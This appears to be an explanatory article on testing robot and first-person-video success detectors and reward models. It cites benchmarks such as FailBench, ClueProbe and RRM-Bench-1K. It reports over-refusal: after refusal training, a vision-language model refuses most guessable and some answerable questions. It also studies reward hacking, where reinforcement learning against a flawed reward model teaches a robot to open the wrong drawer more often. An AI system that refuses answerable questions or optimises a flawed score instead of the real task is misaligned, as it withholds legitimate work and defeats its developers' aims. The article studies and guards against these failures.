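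A robot success detector can be much less accurate on data from other sources than on its developers' own. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. Guardian, a purpose-built failure detector, had a balanced accuracy of 85% and 74% on two collections from its own developers, but averaged 60% on the other 11 sources with both successes and failures.

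An evaluation should report accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures separately, to reveal any detector that gives nearly the same answer whatever the video shows. Two of the FailBench detectors answered "failure" for almost every video. One of them got a perfect score on a source that contains only failures, but both performed at chance wherever successes and failures were balanced.

Next, at least three people should answer the same questions as the detector, using only the frames it receives and with "cannot tell" as an option. If they disagree, the question is ambiguous or the frames don't show enough. If they agree with one another but not with the label, the label is probably wrong. About 300 clips would give a margin of error of four or five percentage points on an agreement rate of 80%.

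### Looking for shortcuts

A model that receives the question but no video should score 50% on a balanced test. If it scores 60%, it can guess some of the answers from the wording. The developer should fine-tune this baseline on the training questions so that it can learn their quirks. A test of when something happened also needs a baseline that always gives the same time, since a fixed guess nearly matched several trained models in Ego4D's PNR challenge.

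Asking about the same clip with two different instructions tests whether a detector uses the instruction or only recognises what success looks like. For a clip of someone putting ice cream in a bowl, one question might be "Did the person successfully put the ice cream in the bowl?" and the other might ask the same about a cone. A detector that ignores the instruction gives the same answer to both. It gets half the answers right but never both in a pair, so the score should count only pairs in which both answers are right.

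In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this fault in Robometer, the reward model trained on about a million recordings. When they changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. EgoHOIBench makes a similar swap for Ego4D, but it tests whether a model can recognise the action, not whether it can tell if the action succeeded.

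### Real failures and unanswerable clips

The detector then needs a test on real failures, rather than on successes that have been cut, reversed or relabelled. Three-quarters of the failures in FailBench occurred naturally. The best detector tested on it, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77% balanced accuracy, and no detector exceeded 60% on assembly tasks where success depended on small parts making contact. Gemma, another Google model, showed a bias towards "success" in its reasoning when the evidence was ambiguous.

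For first-person video, developers can start by testing the detector on the spills and wrong quantities in CaptainCook4D, provided there are enough of them to put an upper limit on the false positive rate. If a detector rejects all of 59 independent failures, the developer can be about 95% confident that it would accept fewer than 5% of failures of the same kind.

The last check uses clips that don't show the outcome. A confident "yes" or "no" on these means the detector is guessing. The prompt must allow another answer, such as the "unjudgeable" verdict in the *WorldFailBench* (2026) prompt for robot videos.

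*EgoExo-Con* (Jung et al., 2025) shows one such clip, in which a person does kneeling push-ups while their own camera records only the ground. The benchmark excludes such videos because the first-person view is insufficient, which is also why they are useful for this check.

*Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ClueProbe, a benchmark of 1,721 questions about 598 clips, half of them from Ego4D. It sorts the questions into answerable, guessable from visible clues, and unanswerable. Two annotators agreed on the category for 57 of 60 questions, so people can apply these labels fairly consistently.

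With an ordinary prompt, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra declined to answer 48% of the unanswerable questions. That rose to 78% when the prompt explicitly allowed a definite answer, a guess or a refusal. With the ordinary prompt and no video, the model declined only 5%. A fluent answer is therefore not evidence that the model used the clip.

Refusal training can also make a model refuse too often. After conventional refusal training, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B refused 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 92% of the guessable ones and 16% of the answerable ones. A version trained to guess from partial evidence still refused 87% of the unanswerable questions, but only 2% of the answerable ones. The test should therefore include ordinary clips too, so that a detector can't score well by refusing everything.

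Results can be much worse on specialised questions. *EgoPass-Bench* (2026), which asks about objects that may affect the wearer's passage, has 72 questions whose correct answer is that the evidence is insufficient. Nine of 14 model configurations got none of them right, and the best got eight right.

### When successes are rare

Even a detector that passes these checks can accept mostly failures if few attempts succeed. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds at 100. A detector that is right 62% of the time on both successes and failures accepts 62 successes and 342 failures, so only 15% of the attempts it accepts are successes.

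If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, *s* the share of successes that the detector accepts and *f* the share of failures that it accepts, then

share of accepted attempts that succeeded = *sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The table gives the results for 100 successes and 900 failures.

| Accuracy on successes | Accuracy on failures | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Real successes among those accepted |
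|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 62% | 62 | 342 | 15% |
| 90% | 34% | 90 | 594 | 13% |
| 34% | 90% | 34 | 90 | 27% |
| 95% | 95% | 95 | 45 | 68% |

The first three detectors all match Flamingo's balanced accuracy of 62% on unseen Ego4D videos. The equal split in the first row and the split in the last row are assumptions. The last row uses Flamingo's approximate accuracy on gear insertion. Even at 95% accuracy, nearly a third of the attempts the detector accepts are failures.

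### RRM-Bench-1K

In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) introduced RRM-Bench-1K, a robotics benchmark that separately measures several of the skills that overall accuracy combines. They used it to test 27 evaluators, including specialised reward models and general-purpose VLMs. Its 1,117 videos show five types of robot attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures arose naturally.

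Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed, failed or undone. A program turned these marks into a progress score that falls when the robot loses something it had achieved. The benchmark also has four sets of contrasting examples:

- In the first, the robot makes the right movement without the effect, such as wiping a table but leaving the stain.
- In the second, it does something competently that breaks the instruction, such as putting a product in the wrong basket.
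- The third covers achievements that are later lost, such as shelving a book and then knocking over the shelf.
- The fourth compares camera views that show the outcome with views that don't.

Many evaluators ranked whole attempts well. In each of 28 tasks, the researchers picked the attempt with the highest final score. When GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, gave the scores, this attempt was the most complete one in 85% of tasks, compared with 44% for a random choice. The researchers also kept the top tenth of all attempts by final score. Of those, 100% were fully complete with Robometer's scores and 93% with RoboReward's, compared with 47% for a random selection.

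That is good evidence for using these scores to filter robot data when about half the attempts succeed, but not when successes are rare. If only 10% of the attempts had succeeded, the top-scoring tenth would be free of failures only if it contained every success.

The evaluators differed more on attempts that looked successful. For each evaluator, the researchers counted how many of the 34 failures in the first two sets scored at least as high as the median completed attempt at the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, a specialised reward model, 9% for Robometer, 56% for TOPReward, and 72% for VLAC-8B, another specialised model. With so few failures, small differences mean little, but the range is wide enough to matter when choosing an evaluator.

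Scores during an attempt were much less reliable. The researchers tested predictions on 17,381 one-second steps in which the true progress changed; it fell in about a tenth of them. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best overall result from a single camera, but it detected only 36% of the falls, and only a third of the falls it reported were real. RoboReward was one of the best filters, but it detected only 4% of the falls. When F1 is averaged over rises and falls, a program that always predicts a rise beats half of the 18 specialised evaluators tested with one camera.

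Drops in progress were especially hard to detect when they followed a placement in the wrong location. General-purpose VLMs comparing two frames at a time detected between 4% and 35% of them. On attempts where progress dropped or the task remained unfinished, the scores from 17 of the 27 evaluators usually followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. A control based only on elapsed time had a perfect VOC but detected no drops in progress.

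Liang, Lin and colleagues also conclude that no evaluator signals when the decisive view is missing. When comparing pairs of frames with the task completely out of view, six of the seven VLMs still predicted progress in 55 to 99% of steps. This result is partly due to the prompt, which required a choice between progress and regress even when the evidence was ambiguous. When the same VLMs scored a whole sequence from these views, their scores stayed nearly constant. ClueProbe suggests that some general-purpose models would often decline to answer if the prompt let them.

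ClueProbe is a partial counterpart for unstaged human video, because it tests whether a clip contains enough evidence, though not whether an attempt succeeded. Another first-person benchmark, *EGOILLUSION* (2025), does test whether actions are complete, but it defines a complete action as one that returns the object to its initial state. Opening and closing a drawer would count under that definition but slicing an onion wouldn't, so a high score is little evidence that a model can detect success.

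### What each use requires

There is no agreed pass mark for a success detector. Liang, Lin and colleagues argue that a reward must match the task more closely the more opportunity a policy has to optimise against it. The uses below are ordered from least to most demanding, based on that principle and on how serious an uncorrected error would be.

| Use | What a wrong verdict does | What to check first |
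|---|---|---|
| Searching footage | Wastes a viewer's time or hides a clip | How many clips a person must watch |
| Filtering data | Adds a bad example or removes a good one | The share of real successes among accepted clips |
| Evaluating agents | Can make the worse policy look better | Whether error rates are the same for each policy |
| Stopping a robot | Interrupts good work or lets a failure continue | Errors over a whole attempt, and delay |
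| Serving as a reward | Makes a false success more frequent | The scores of each common kind of failure |

**Searching footage** is the safest use because a person checks the results. If a developer is looking for failures in 1,000 clips of everyday video and 10 clips contain one, a detector that is 62% accurate on both successes and failures flags about 382 clips, of which about six are failures. At 95% accuracy, it flags about 59 clips, of which nine or ten are failures. The weaker detector saves some work, but the stronger one makes it practical to collect the rare failures needed for training.

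**Filtering data** can work with an imperfect detector because the training set is fixed, so the policy can't produce more of whatever the detector wrongly accepts. Du and colleagues used Flamingo to select successful gear demonstrations and trained a policy for each of the six tasks by behaviour cloning. In 20 trials per task, the policies succeeded 55 to 75% of the time. The researchers tested only large-gear insertion in a harder setting, where other gears might already be in place. In 100 trials, the policy succeeded 30% of the time with Flamingo as the filter and 33% with the purpose-built detector.

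The three-point difference could easily be due to chance, so the purpose-built detector's higher accuracy on that task (99% against 95%) brought no clear benefit. But the experiment didn't include a policy trained on unfiltered demonstrations, so we can't tell how much either filter helped. It also used a detector trained on the same robot and tasks. A filter with 62% accuracy might let through far more failures.

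**Evaluating agents** can require much higher accuracy, because the differences between policies are often small. A detector measures a success rate of

*f* + (*s* − *f*) × true success rate

If the detector classifies 62% of successful attempts and 62% of failed attempts correctly, policies that succeed 40% and 50% of the time appear to succeed 47.6% and 50% of the time. The ten-point gap shrinks to 2.4 points, so detecting it takes about 17 times as many attempts. With 95% accuracy on both, the gap is still nine points.

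More attempts don't help if one policy's failures look more like successes than the other's. Suppose the detector accepts 45% of the weaker policy's failures but 38% of the stronger one's. The weaker policy then appears to succeed 51.8% of the time, more often than the stronger one. A person should therefore label a sample of attempts from each policy and estimate the detector's error rates for each policy separately.

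**Stopping a robot** gives the detector many chances to make a mistake. In the two-frame test, GPT-6.1 Sol reported a setback in 8% of the steps where the task was advancing. If its errors were independent and the robot stopped at the first reported setback, it would wrongly interrupt about 70% of successful 15-second attempts. Requiring several warnings would reduce false alarms but delay the response. The detector must also be fast, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that running a large VLM during an attempt takes a lot of computation.

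A detector that stops the robot when the task appears complete can also stop it when the task has not been done. Robometer's published training method ends an attempt when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. When Luo and colleagues applied this rule to simulated attempts to open a drawer, 73% of successes and 89% of attempts that opened the wrong drawer triggered it.

### Why training finds the false positives

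In reinforcement learning, the detector's scores influence what the robot tries next, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent whether or not the score is correct. A false positive that was rare in the test set can therefore become common, so that the original test accuracy no longer applies to the robot's new attempts. Policies can exploit the over-generous scores reported by Tian and colleagues in this way.

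Luo and colleagues tested this by training a simulated robot to open the middle of three drawers. They counted a success if the robot opened it at least 54 mm. If it didn't, but opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further than it already was, they counted a wrong-object failure. These measurements came from the simulator, so they didn't depend on the reward model.

The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Five training runs used Robometer's estimated probability of success at the end of each attempt as the reward. Five control runs used the simulator's exact record of task completion instead. Each run had 5,040 training attempts, followed by 512 test attempts.

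| Reward | Change in successes | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B (three runs) | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Exact task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The small rise in wrong-object failures in the control runs could be chance. Training with Robometer as the reward produced 9.2 points more of these failures than training with exact completion, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. The starting policy and training method were the same, so this is strong evidence that the reward caused the additional failures.

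The usual checks did not reveal the problem. Task success rose, and Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures were easy to recognise because the robot had made little progress. The figure dropped to 54%, close to chance, when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures.

The mathematics explains why the policy learned both behaviours. Training of this kind usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

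new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(score ÷ β)

Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all attempts, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. The table shows the formula's results with an illustrative β of 0.5, using the average score for each kind of attempt in place of individual scores.

| Outcome | Before training | Average score | Formula's result | Measured result |
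|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 30% | 27.4% |
| Wrong object | 14.1% | 0.61 | 23% | 25.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 47% | 47.6% |

Successes have the highest average score, but wrong-object failures also score far above the typical attempt. Training therefore replaces many of the low-scoring failures with successes or wrong-object failures. A robot can learn to make a particular mistake more often even when its reward model scores successes highest on average.

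The effect carried over to a real robot arm. In 120 trials for each type of policy, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the starting policy to 24.2% after training with Robometer in simulation. Policies trained with exact completion opened the wrong drawer in 10.0% of trials.

### A check before training

A developer can check for this problem before training the policy. Luo and colleagues propose running the starting policy, labelling each kind of failure, and comparing the average score for each kind with the average score of the attempts it could replace. For the drawer, those are all the attempts. If wrong-object failures score above this average, training is likely to make them more common.

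In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube while a similar cube was nearby. The starting policy chose cubes by position, so it mostly stacked the wrong cube in place of the right one, and the researchers compared those two outcomes. Before training, the researchers predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

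The check was right in all nine of their main studies, although they made two of the predictions after training. It took between 120 and 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label by hand on a real robot. Its main limitation is that someone has to know which kinds of failure to look for, and a policy may produce new kinds during training.

One useful test for a detector trained on Ego4D's point-of-no-return (PNR) labels is a clip of an unfinished action, such as someone touching the ice cream with the scoop and then stopping. Du and colleagues call for a thorough study of false positives and false negatives before anyone uses their detector as a reward.

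When the check finds a problem, gentler training only slows it down. Luo and colleagues instead copied the simulator's final state, moved every object the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, and had Robometer score the new pictures. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then looked as if it had achieved nothing. Training with this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training with exact completion. This repair isn't possible with ordinary video, because nobody can put the objects back and film the scene again.

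### The case for using an imperfect reward

Training with a flawed reward can still be better than not training. Robometer raised success on the drawer task from 17.2% to 27.4% in simulation, and from 10.8% to 17.5% on the real arm. In the two stacking arrangements that passed the check, it raised success to 88% and 84% without any repair to the reward. These results support testing a reward model on the particular policy and task before rejecting it for low average accuracy.

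Whether the improvement is worthwhile depends on how serious the new failures are. After training with Robometer, the real arm opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. That may be acceptable in a laboratory, where someone can close the drawer and continue training, but a similar mistake would be much harder to accept from a robot that pours hot water or handles medicine.
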